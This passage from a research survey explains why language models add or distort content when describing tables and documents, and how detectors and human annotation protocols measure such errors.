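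*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The probability of each word depends on the source, the words generated so far, and patterns in the model's weights. A model can therefore generate a word the source doesn't support simply because that word usually follows the ones before it.

Suppose the model that described the 1939 Currie Cup as the first one gave "first" a probability of 0.60. We can measure how much the table contributed by deleting it, keeping the words already written and computing the probability again. If it is still 0.55, the table contributed little, and the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.60/0.55), is about 0.09. For "Transvaal", the name of the opposing team, the probability might be 0.60 with the table and 0.01 without it, which gives 4.09. Both words have the same probability with the table, so we need the probability without it to tell which word depends on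 the table.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Researchers first used this comparison to score whole summaries and dialogue responses. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied it to single sentences by averaging the log ratio over a sentence's tokens:

gap(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

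The test sentences came from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data in which people have marked the unsupported spans. Bouke measured how often a randomly chosen unsupported sentence had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across six scoring models, the result ranged from 0.717 to 0.745. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is when the source is present, gave 0.597 to 0.666.

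The comparison is informative but far from decisive. An unsupported sentence on the same topic as the source also becomes less likely when the source is removed. The probability of a supported sentence may barely change if the model could have written it from memory. For example, the gap would probably be small for "The Rockets play in Houston", even though the box score lists the city. On a set of short factual answers, which models can often produce from memory, the score fell to 0.603.

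A sentence can also depend on the source without being supported by it. "Denver beat Houston 108–96" takes its names and numbers from the box score, so most of its words would have a large gap, but Houston won the game. Bouke's scoring models also did not produce the sentences they scored, so a gap may not reflect how the original writer used the source.

Another version compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model chose. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide how strongly to favor words from the source. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For "first", with all other words lumped together, it would be about 0.002. This version seems weaker as a detector. With the same scoring model, Bouke's two divergence measures scored 0.65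 and 0.61, while the simple gap scored 0.745.

A small gap shows that the source contributed little, but not what took its place. The main proposed causes predict different errors:

| Proposed cause | Error it should produce | Effect of the source on the probability of the wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge outweighs the source | A remembered value in place of the listed one (intrinsic), or a remembered extra (extrinsic) | Small or negative |
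| The model builds on its own earlier mistake | Further claims that fit the mistake, of either type | Small |
| The model neglects the middle of a long input | Omissions and distorted details (intrinsic) | Small |
| The model miscounts, miscompares or miscalculates | Wrong totals, rankings or winners (intrinsic) | Often large |
| The model answers although the source lacks the answer | A plausible invented detail (extrinsic) | Small |

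These are predictions, and the evidence for the five causes is very uneven.

### Stored knowledge that conflicts with the source

Llama 4 Scout's input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote 1620, the year it had learned in training. Researchers study such conflicts between a source and a model's training by changing a fact in a passage and checking which version the model repeats.

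Experiments differ widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their stored answer. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the stored answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent text that supported the altered fact, models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, although newer models may account for some of it. If evidence quality matters this much, models may be especially likely to override tables, because a cell gives a value without supporting text, but this inference still needs to be tested.

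Models can still depart from a source when they are instructed to use only that source. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when the context contradicted the model's stored knowledge, even on tasks that required only the context.

Some experiments compare a benchmark about real events with a different one about invented events, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the second benchmark is harder. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids this problem by filling the same document templates with either real or fictitious details, which keeps the structure and the logic of the questions constant. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, which is good evidence that some of their success on real documents comes from memory rather than from reading. The result is weaker evidence about how models handle conflicts between a document and what they remember, since they have no memorized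 facts about an invented person.

Models can also rely too heavily on a source. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models that ignore a new premise and models that rely too heavily on it even when the question also requires stored knowledge. For a system that only has to report a table, the dangerous failure is ignoring the information it is given.

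Researchers have also looked for the model components responsible. In current language models, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of them, called retrieval heads, specialize in copying from the context. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that switching off all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 cut its accuracy at recalling details from the context from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 other heads at random had no effect. In Qwen2.5, switching off 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 58%.

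Copying thus causally depends on these heads, at least in those two models, but the heads do not necessarily fail whenever a model substitutes a remembered fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads that favored the context and heads that favored memory switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. There may therefore be no fixed set of "memory heads" that causes these substitutions.

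### Errors that build on the model's own words

During training, a model predicts each token of a reference text from the correct tokens before it. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, including any mistakes, which it has had little training in continuing from. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *BRIDO* (2025), citing a 2020 paper by Wang and Sennrich, calls it a major source of hallucination. For example, once the Currie Cup model had written that Western Province won, a further clause about lifting the trophy would have fitted that sentence better than it fitted the table.

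The guess about the Suns' next opponent is different because the model's training included many examples of continuing the words that lead up to it.

If earlier mistakes lead to later ones, mistakes should become more common toward the end of a text. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had models summarize long documents, split each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported the facts in each part. With Wikipedia inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles fell in the middle and then recovered, so the decline is not simply a feature of summaries.

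Mistral 7B, however, showed no consistent decline. Yang and colleagues connect this to attention. Llama placed nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its own summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral spread its attention about evenly. This is only a weak correlation because it rests on two contrasting models.

They tried to fix the problem with a decoding method that strengthens the source's influence. It raised Llama's scores in the first four parts but left the last at 0.64. If too little influence from the source were the whole cause, the last part should have gained the most. Summarizing the document in chunks and merging the results raised the last part to 0.75. The scoring method may also contribute to the last part's low score, because it compares each fact with one piece of the document at a time and could mark down a closing sentence that correctly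 combines several.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives three possible reasons for errors late in a long text: early mistakes may lead to later ones, the text may become harder to keep track of, or the model may run out of reliable facts and turn to doubtful ones. The paper is about facts recalled from memory, but a summarizer that has to reach a certain length could also run out of material it can report with confidence.

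*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of individual fragments using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique works backward through the model and divides the credit for each output token among the tokens before it. Unsupported fragments drew more on the model's own earlier text and less on the source than supported ones did.

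This is consistent with exposure bias, but it would also be true of almost any invented detail. If the source doesn't mention the Suns' next game, a sentence about that game has to draw on something else. A better test would have a model continue two versions of the same text, one with a mistake and one with the mistake corrected, and compare the continuations. Without such a test, exposure bias is a plausible cause of unsupported content, but nobody can say how much of that content it causes.

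### Material in the middle of long inputs

Language models often make less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information near either end. This can lead them to omit that information, which is a failure of coverage. The output is unfaithful when a model includes the information but gets it wrong.

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found that on four of six datasets, summary sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first or last. They scored each sentence against the document that supported it best, because comparing a whole summary with a single document can understate its faithfulness. If a summary has five sentences, each faithful to a different one of five documents, any single document supports only 20% of it. The matching is imperfect, since a wholly invented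 sentence does not belong to any document.

Because documents in the middle may differ from the others in content, Wan and colleagues also moved the most important documents to the top, middle or bottom of the input and had GPT-4o summarize them again:

| Dataset | Average input, words | Important documents at top | In the middle | At bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 805 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
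| PubMed | 2,850 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 4,926 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv | 5,826 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay | 87,913 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The numbers are faithfulness percentages from an automatic checker. Because only the order changed, the experiment can show whether order affects faithfulness. It clearly did on SummHay, where the score was 21.9 points higher for the bottom position than for the top. Evidence for a special weakness in the middle is limited. The middle was the worst position on only two of the five datasets, and the larger of those two drops came on the shortest inputs. On PubMed and ArXiv, whose "documents" are sections of one scientific paper, the middle scored slightly higher than the other positions.

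The position of information in the source appears to affect faithfulness, but the direction of the effect depends on the material and its length. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The same effect could be tested in tables by shuffling the rows of a long table and checking whether errors stay in the same positions or move with the rows.

### Counting, comparison and arithmetic

Many sentences about tables state something that no cell contains, so a model cannot copy it. To report that the 1956 motorcycle season had six races, for example, a model has to count them, and unless it writes out its working, it has to finish counting before it writes the number. The resulting errors should be intrinsic, such as when a ToTTo model wrote "eight" instead of "six".

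Arithmetic errors should also be hard to detect by comparing the text's probability with and without the source, because nearly all of the probability of a total that is off by one may come from the table. On RAGTruth, Bouke's strongest detector, which adds perplexity and sentence length to this comparison, found contradictions about as well as additions (0.777 and 0.770). That result did not separate out arithmetic errors, so it doesn't establish whether they are hard to detect this way.

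We have the least evidence about what causes this kind of error. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that comes close to being an example. A business record listed Monday's hours as "0:0-0:0", but Llama 2 13B wrote that the restaurant was open from 11:00 to 21:00, Monday to Sunday. The model may have failed to compare Monday with the other days. It may just as well have followed the familiar pattern of a restaurant that opens every day, in which case the error belongs with those caused by stored knowledge.

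Sundararajan and colleagues found that making table cells clearer prevented many errors in reports of election results, but their corrections changed several things at once. One could isolate the arithmetic by adding only a cell with the correct total or ranking. Any errors this removed would have come from calculation, and the rest would need another explanation.

### Pressure to answer when the source has no answer

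A user may ask for a detail that the source lacks. The faithful response is to say so, but a model trained to be helpful has seen many more answers than refusals. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of their three question sets supply passages, some of which lack the answer. The third has questions with no definitive answer.

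They looked at the scores a model gives to possible first tokens, before these scores become probabilities. Let *z*꜀ be the highest score for a token that begins an answer, and *z*ₐ the highest for one that begins a reply such as "I don't know". The margin is

Δ = *z*꜀ − *z*ₐ

A positive margin favors answering. In 97.6% of cases, the margin's sign matched whether the model then answered. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did detect that something was missing. However, it was still zero or above for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

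Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which transform the information at each position. To find which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues learned which ones they could switch off. Typically, about 5% of the components accounted for the choice between answering and abstaining. Those that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh them.

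Interventions support a causal role for the abstaining components. When the researchers multiplied the output of these components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. However, removing the components that supposedly favored answering made the models answer more often, which does not fit a simple division into two opposing groups. The apparent reason is that those components also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

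This is the best causal evidence for any of the five causes, but it concerns question answering. A system that writes basketball reports isn't asked for the Suns' next opponent, and it can stay faithful by ending the report early. It is unknown whether the same components control whether it stops or writes another sentence.

### Internal signs of unsupported spans

Other studies start from unsupported spans and look for internal activity that accompanies them. Xiong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that became active just before unsupported numbers and dates, for instance at the word "of" in "at the age of" when the source gave no age.

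Intervening on this feature suggests that it counteracts the invention rather than causing it. Setting the feature to zero made the model write an age of 25, and a negative value made it write 30. A high value made it write "an unspecified age". The feature thus behaves more like a warning that is usually too weak to change the output. However, the causal evidence consists of a few chosen examples, and some of the other features become active only after the error has begun, too late to prevent it.

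The method detects unsupported content much better than asking the model does. Using features from Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.845 on RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs, on the same scale as Bouke's results, while the same model scored 0.495 when asked to judge the texts. But a detector trained on data-to-text outputs scored only 0.539 on summaries, barely better than chance, and one trained on summaries scored 0.644 on data-to-text. The signs of unsupported content apparently differ in part between table descriptions and summaries, which is a reason for caution about applying findings from summarization to tables.

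Attention alone is also an incomplete indicator of hallucination. According to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), a translation system that hallucinates is often ignoring the source almost entirely, which is visible in its attention. Summarizers often attend to the right passage but infer more than it supports, so attention is only partly useful for detecting their hallucinations.

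Correlations can also point to the wrong component. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons both by how closely their activity tracked the information in question and by the effect of disabling them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models. Hu and colleagues' attributions and Yang and colleagues' attention weights are both correlational, so they could also point to the wrong component.

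Research on models that take both images and text has used stronger designs. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), researchers disabled selected attention heads in five such models. Disabling one group lowered the rate of hallucination, disabling another raised it, and disabling random heads changed little. Applying this design to generating text from tables would be a natural next step.

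### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before their answer. This could help with a table, because a model can write down a count and check it before using it. It could also make the answer less faithful to the source, because the model can draw on any inference in the intermediate text, including one the source doesn't support.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) with GPT-4.1 under various prompts. They used 100 examples from each of eight datasets, including SciGen, which pairs tables from scientific papers with descriptions. GPT-5 had the best average scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness. Human judges also gave it a higher score, 4.42, than the 3.98 they gave GPT-4.1 when it extracted key sentences before summarizing them. But GPT-5 differs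 from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative. As Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's setting from minimal to high, both faithfulness scores fell on all three datasets they tested, SciGen among them, while similarity to the references stayed about the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no such clear pattern. On one of the two measures, AlignScore, its results changed as follows:

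| Limit on reasoning tokens | News articles | Scientific papers | SciGen tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.878 | 0.989 |
| 256 | 0.616 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.987 |

A little reasoning gave the best score in every column, and more reasoning gave lower scores. On the scientific papers, however, the second measure, SummaC, was highest at 1,024 tokens, where AlignScore was lowest. The scores for tables are all so close to 1 that they can barely differ.

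Yuan and Zhang suggest that models "over-think" the source and fill gaps that are not there. In one of their examples, a cooking guide recommended cutting vegetables into two- to three-inch pieces for cooking and said raw pieces could be longer. GPT-4.1 summarized the guide in separate chunks, combined the summaries, and applied the two- to three-inch length to every piece. The error came from a prompting method that splits up the task rather than from a reasoning model's own deliberation.

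It is plausible that reasoning leads models to misread fewer values but add more inferences, but the scores do not establish this because they do not distinguish the two kinds of error. An automatic measure may also penalize a correct inference because no sentence in the source states it. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in earlier evaluations, reasoning did not reliably lead models to indicate when information was missing. To test the explanation, people would have to label errors by type in outputs from the same model at several reasoning levels, preferably on tables that require some counting.

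## How people annotate unsupported content

To measure how often a system adds or distorts content, researchers have people read its texts and mark what the source does not support. They also score automatic checkers by how well the checkers reproduce people's labels. Before annotation starts, they must decide how much text each label covers, which labels to offer, who will annotate and how to combine several people's answers. These decisions can change the measured error rate by a factor of ten or more.

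### How much text each label covers

A system's error rate depends on whether researchers count claims, sentences or texts. Suppose each text has five sentences of four claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of sentences contain at least one unsupported claim, as do 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of texts.

The 33% figure assumes that errors are independent. With an average of 0.4 unsupported claims per text, the share of texts containing at least one could be as high as 40%, if no text had more than one, or as low as 2%, if every claim in the affected texts were unsupported.

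The unit counted can also change which system looks better. In the study of news summaries by Maynez and colleagues, 63.3% of the summaries from PtGen, a system that can copy words from the article, contained an extrinsic hallucination, compared with 64.1% for BertS2S, a system built on BERT. But PtGen's unsupported passages were longer. In total, three annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in PtGen's summaries and 9,302 in BertS2S's.

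Annotators who mark spans (short stretches of words) show a developer exactly where a system goes wrong. But marking spans takes longer than judging the whole text, and annotators disagree over boundaries. One may mark "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics". Judging the whole text avoids disagreements over boundaries and can catch errors that no single part contains. For example, a summary might put two supported sentences in an order that reverses the events, or leave a pronoun pointing to the wrong person. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries for this reason. But a text with one wrong word then gets the same label as a text that is wrong throughout.

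Researchers can also collect labels for small units of text and combine them into one label for a larger unit. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sentence of an answer, then gave the whole answer the most severe of those labels, so an answer with nine supported sentences and one contradicted sentence counts as unfaithful.

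### Who annotates and how their answers combine

People miss errors, especially when the source is long. The 18 annotators who worked for Chen and colleagues had two rounds of training, but individually they chose the right label only about 77% of the time. When two annotators gave the same label, it was right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and the question were yes-or-no, a label they agreed on would be right 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or about 92% of the time. With the four labels used here, it should be right even more often. The observed 89% is lower, which suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, a problem that adding more annotators can only partly fix.

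Chen and colleagues collected more labels for disputed sentences. In the first third of the data, two annotators labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labeled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two did. For the remaining two thirds, the researchers dropped the weakest annotators and had three people label every sample. They identified the weakest with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate by comparing their labels with everyone else's.

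*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a less labor-intensive design for a set of 900 answers. One annotator labeled all of them, and another independently labeled 300. The second annotator's labels were used only to estimate reliability, so any mistakes in the original labels remained uncorrected.

When several people mark the same text, the rule for merging their marks can matter as much as their skill. Suppose each of three annotators finds 70% of the real errors and wrongly marks 5% of the supported claims, all independently:

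| A claim counts as an error if it has a mark from | Real errors found | Supported claims wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 97% | 14% |
| At least two annotators | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three annotators | 34% | 0.01% |

Taking the majority label from several annotators probably has a smaller advantage over using a single annotator than it appears, because annotators tend to miss the same hard errors.

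Poor labels also distort the scores of automatic checkers. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of their final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed. The F1 score of the same language-model judge fell from 0.69 to between 0.65 and 0.68, depending on how they chose the replacements. When they instead flipped 15% of the labels at random, it fell to 0.61.

### Marking every error in a basketball report

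Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol as a gold standard for long texts about complex data, so that researchers could test cheaper methods against it. Annotators read a computer-written report of a basketball game, mark every span that is wrong and assign it to one of six categories:

- **Number:** a wrong number, in digits or words.
- **Name:** a wrong person, place, organization or day of the week.
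- **Word:** any other wrong word.
- **Context:** a phrase that leads readers to a false conclusion because of the text around it.
- **Not checkable:** a statement that annotators cannot check, or cannot check in reasonable time.
- **Other:** a last resort for errors that fit nowhere else.

The categories are deliberately simple. In pilot studies, some annotators struggled with more linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression". Other annotators overused the "other" category, so the final instructions discouraged its use.

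Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had the most success with highly rated workers who held US bachelor's degrees. To qualify, each candidate had to annotate a text and find at least 70% of its known errors. Of the 18 people who attempted this test, 10 made no effort and 4 fell short. One passed but took no further work. The other three, all men who regularly played or watched basketball, annotated all 21 reports in the study.

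Each annotator earned US$8 per report, or roughly US$20 an hour. With Amazon's 20% fee, three annotators cost US$28.80 per report, or about US$30. The researchers also spent about half an hour on each report. Using five annotators instead of three made little difference to the results.

Many errors can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, Solomon Hill had 30 and 6, and the report says Williams had 30 and 6. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, or just the name. Under the protocol, annotators choose the version with the fewest corrections, so they mark one name error.

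The researchers then merge the three sets of annotations by hand. They ignore small differences in where a span begins or ends, and they correct annotations that break the guidelines. For example, if both numbers in "30-20" are wrong, that counts as two errors even if an annotator marked only one. They settle any remaining disagreements by majority vote.

Thomson and Reiter illustrate the result with a five-sentence report on the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns. They assembled it from fragments of several systems' output, with some adjustments. It contains 12 errors:

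| Marked words | Category | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| "2", in the Grizzlies' record of 5-2 | Number | 0 |
| "Monday" | Name | Wednesday |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | Name | US Airways Center |
| "strong", about the Grizzlies' first half | Word | They did not play well in that half |
| "out-scored", about the same half | Word | The Suns scored more |
| "59", the Grizzlies' points in that half | Number | 46 |
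| "42", the Suns' points in that half | Number | 52 |
| "leading", about Marc Gasol's 18 points | Word | Mike Conley led the team with 24 |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" | Context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| "averaging 19 points", about Thomas's season | Not checkable | Records do not give averages for part of a season |
| "on the road", about the Suns' next game | Word | They would play at home |
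| "Boston Celtics", as the next opponent | Name | Sacramento Kings |

Every sentence contains at least one error, so judging by sentence would give an error rate of 100%. A much better report with only one error per sentence would get the same rate.

Four of the 12 errors are in the sentence about the first half. Annotators could also fix that sentence by swapping the two teams' names and correcting both numbers. They would still count four errors, but two would be name errors instead of word errors. When Thomson and Reiter later extended the corpus to 90 reports, they told annotators to prioritize names over numbers and numbers over words, which seems to favor the swap.

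Finding the fewest corrections can be hard. One of the later reports praises a nonexistent Toronto Raptors player called "Dwyane Dragic". Two annotators took this to be Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and needed seven corrections to make the sentence true. The third took it to be Lou Williams of the Raptors and needed nine. The rule favors the first reading because it needs fewer corrections, but Thomson and Reiter concede that it is unclear which annotation is "correct" apart from the rule.

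### What the basketball annotators found

The 21 reports in the original study came from three neural systems and averaged 289 words. The annotators found 418 errors in them, or about 20 per report:

| Category | Errors | All three annotators agreed | One annotator marked no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
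| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No majority for any category | 21 | 0 | 14 |

All three annotators agreed on about 70% of number and name errors, but on only 36% of word errors. A reader can look up a number or a name, while a word such as "led" calls for judgment. If one player has 25 points but no assists or rebounds, and a teammate has 22 points, 10 assists and 10 rebounds, people can reasonably disagree about who led the team.

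For 160 errors, two annotators agreed on the category and the third did not. In 103 of those cases, the third had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that most were real errors that the third annotator had overlooked.

The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for the type of error. This figure seems to leave out cases where an annotator marked nothing. If "no error" is counted as a category, the published counts give a kappa of about 0.58. Neither figure includes spans that only one person marked, and both describe the annotations after the researchers corrected breaches of the guidelines. The annotators were good at classifying errors they had all found but less reliable at finding them. This is a good reason to pay for three annotators.

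Reiter (2023), in *evaluating factual accuracy in complex data to text*, judged that the protocol "works far better than anything else I have seen" for complex data. Reiter helped invent the protocol, so this is not an independent assessment. The original study also had no human-written reports for comparison, but Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, later examined mistakes by human authors too.

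The protocol becomes impractical when errors are rare. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a published sports story should average at most 0.1 errors, and a medical report used in clinical decisions fewer than 0.001. At US$30 per text, annotating a thousand reports from a system that averages 0.001 errors per report would cost US$30,000 and reveal about one error.

### Additions and distortions in 2,500 summaries

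Maynez and colleagues studied much shorter texts. They took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. For each article, they evaluated the journalist's summary and one from each of four systems, 2,500 summaries in all. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported spans in each summary and labeled them as intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore all other aspects of the summary's quality.

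The table gives percentages of summaries. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words:

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (can copy words) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S (transformer without pretraining) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
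| BertS2S (transformer that starts from BERT) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | – |

The journalists added more unsupported content than any of the systems. In XSum, the "summary" is the introductory sentence above the article, and the article often does not repeat the information in it. But the journalists rarely distorted the article, while the systems did so in 17% to 20% of summaries. This again suggests that systems learn from their references to add unsupported content, while their distortions have other causes.

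Requiring all three annotators to agree makes these rates conservative. At least one annotator seems to have marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%), compared with about 77% under the unanimous rule. Fleiss' kappa for the word-by-word labels was between 0.67 and 0.73.

In a separate round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether those 1,869 summaries were true. By the unanimous rule, 7.8% of all BertS2S summaries were unfaithful but true, or about 11% of its unfaithful summaries. For PtGen the share was about 3%. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

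That conclusion probably overstates how many individual additions were false. The annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a correct date counted as erroneous if the same sentence also contained a wrong name. The unanimity requirement probably matters less here, because the annotators agreed closely about truth (kappa 0.88 to 0.91).

Maynez and colleagues also compared these judgments with automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the summaries in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for ROUGE-2 and 0.431 for the score of an entailment model. The entailment score's correlation with truth was lower, at 0.264, as we would expect of a score based only on the article.

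Although the correlation of 0.431 is modest, the researchers got more faithful summaries by using the entailment model to choose among the four systems' outputs for each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

### Judging the text before seeing the source

The annotation procedure for AIS, the framework built on the "according to" test, has two stages. Annotators first read the generated text without its source and decide whether they can understand everything it says. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the text. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first. Readers tend to cooperate with a writer, so when they can see the source, they use it to work out what a pronoun refers to without noticing that the text left this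 unclear.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, judged the texts. Five of them judged each text, and the majority answer was final. They could set aside a text that was too garbled to judge. In the pilot, they also wrote a justification for every answer, which helped the researchers find misunderstandings and revise the instructions.

For tables, the annotators judged 200 outputs from each of five models trained on ToTTo. One model produced the claim that Churchill had won the 1877 New York state election with 371,798 votes, ahead of Tremain, Bostwick and Soule. All four names were in one row of the table, but that row listed a party's candidates for different offices, so they had not run against each other. Churchill also appears to have lost his own race. An annotator who only checked that the names were in the table would have missed this.

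The attribution score can mislead because it covers only the texts that pass the first stage. ByT5-Base scored 88.5% and T5-Base 86.6%, so ByT5-Base looks slightly more faithful. But annotators could interpret only 78.9% of ByT5-Base's outputs, compared with 91.1% of T5-Base's. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of outputs that passed both stages, about 70% for ByT5-Base and about 79% for T5-Base. If the 5% of T5-Base's outputs that annotators set aside count as failures, its share falls to 75%, which is still higher than ByT5-Base's.

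The annotators agreed more about table descriptions than about summaries of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset:

| | ToTTo tables | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable: pairs of annotators who agreed | 95% | 80% |
| Interpretable: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Attributable: pairs of annotators who agreed | 92% | 89% |
| Attributable: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 | 0.69 |
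| Average time per text late in the study | 194 seconds | 264 seconds |

Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the summaries and discussed them until they reached a consensus. The annotators matched this consensus fairly well on attribution (alpha of 0.61), but no better than chance on whether a summary was interpretable (alpha of −0.04). Summaries in this dataset come from the bullet points above a news story, which are terse and leave much unexplained, and the annotators accepted more of them as interpretable than the researchers did.

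So the annotators agreed with each other more than with the people who wrote the definition. Annotators on a team can agree because they share a habit or because they read the guidelines correctly, so it is worth having someone outside the team judge a sample too.

### Support that depends on outside knowledge

Some texts are hard to classify even when people read them carefully. For example, a news story says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would call the summary supported. The AIS definition refers to a "generic hearer" but doesn't specify whether that hearer would know this.

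Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give such sentences their own label in VeriGray, a collection of annotated summaries. Let *D* be the document and *E* knowledge about the world outside it, and write ⊨ for "logically implies". A sentence *s* is *out-dependent* if

*D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s*

In words, the document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Knowledge of the language itself does not count as outside knowledge. The full set of labels is:

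| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document states every part of the sentence in equivalent words | A jet's "black box" was opened in Moscow on Friday |
| Implicitly supported | The sentence follows from the document, which does not state all of it | This is not the first World Championships awarded without bidding |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | A title fight is McGregor's eighth defense (it was his opponent's) |
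| Fabricated | The document does not contradict the sentence, but even outside knowledge does not support it | Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one |
| Out-dependent | The sentence follows only with outside knowledge | Nicklaus won the Masters six times |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence or document lead to different labels | See the Turkish example below |
| No fact | The sentence makes no factual statement | An offer to tell the reader more |

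A weakness of the out-dependent label is that it covers both knowledge that a reader needs to understand the source, as with the green jacket, and any true fact that a model adds, such as the correct "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race. These cases seem different, since the story about Nicklaus does report his victories, though indirectly, while the article about London never gives the year of the election. One could even argue that "green jacket" is just golfers' language for a Masters title, which would make the sentence about Nicklaus supported.

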